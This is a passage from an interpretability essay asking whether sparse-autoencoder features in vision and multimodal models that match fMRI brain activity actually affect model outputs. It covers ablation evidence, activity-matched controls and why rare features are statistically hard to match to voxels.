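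The Qwen3-Omni result is still the best available evidence that a brain-aligned group of SAE features can matter to a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that these features matter more than other equally active features. It also concerns networks spread across the whole cortex rather than regions such as the FFA.

### Matched or not, used or not

Brain matching and use can occur in four combinations. None of them has a fully tested example among SAE features in vision models.

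| Matches the brain | Removal changes the output | Closest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The 98 brain-aligned features in Qwen3-Omni | Equally active controls, and tests of single features |
| Yes | No | The brain-aligned features in MiniCPM and Ming | A check for redundancy, and a wider range of tasks |
| No | Yes | The "blue feathers" feature in CLIP | A comparison with brain data |
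| No | No | The control features in Qwen3-Omni | Tests on more tasks, since they did match the brain somewhat |

The second row poses the biggest problem for validating features with brain data. If the MiniCPM and Ming results are correct, a model can contain features that match brain activity without depending on them for the tasks tested. But other features may have compensated for the removed ones, which the models might still need for tasks outside the five benchmarks.

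A single example in each row would not be enough to establish how useful brain matching is. To find out, researchers could remove the features of a CLIP SAE one at a time, measure how much the model's output changes, and correlate the size of the change with each feature's best match in the NSD. They would need to compare features that are active equally often and equally strongly, because more active features tend to score higher on both measures. If the correlation disappeared, brain matching would not help predict a feature's effect on the output beyond what its activity already predicts. If the correlation remained, matching could help researchers decide which features to test first, but they would still need to remove those features to measure their effects.

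### Why a feature can matter and match nothing

A model may use a feature for something that people's brains don't do. AION-1 depends heavily on whether a detection map marks an object at the centre of the field. Removing that information would drastically change the model's brightness estimates, but there is no reason to expect a patch of visual cortex for it. CLIP learned from internet captions and may likewise rely on logos, watermarks or photographic styles that matter little to human vision.

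Even when the brain has the same information, the neurons that carry it may be too scattered for fMRI to detect, or the brain may divide the information into different features. The match may also lie outside the visual cortex. The Topo-Omni researchers used their model to find film clips that should activate two groups of units, one for animals and one for natural landscapes. They looked at fMRI data from 83 people who had watched the clips. In both cases, the strongest responses clustered in the right prefrontal cortex. This is one dataset, and clips of animals and landscapes differ from the others in many ways, including how many people they show. But if the finding is right, researchers who looked only at visual regions would wrongly conclude that the brain has no counterpart to these units.

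Rare features are the hardest to match. Suppose a feature is active at a constant strength on a share $p$ of the photographs, and that a voxel's average response to those photographs is $a$ standard deviations higher than to the rest. If the voxel's responses have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is

$$r = a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

A feature for accordions might be active on 10 of 10,000 photographs. Even if the voxel's response rose by a full standard deviation on each of them, the correlation would be only 0.03. The best of 12,288 noise features would typically reach about 0.04, so the search would pick a noise feature even though the accordion feature's match is real and strong. The accordion feature could still be essential for recognising accordions. Researchers would find that out only by removing it and testing the model on pictures of accordions, since an average over all classes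 would hardly change.
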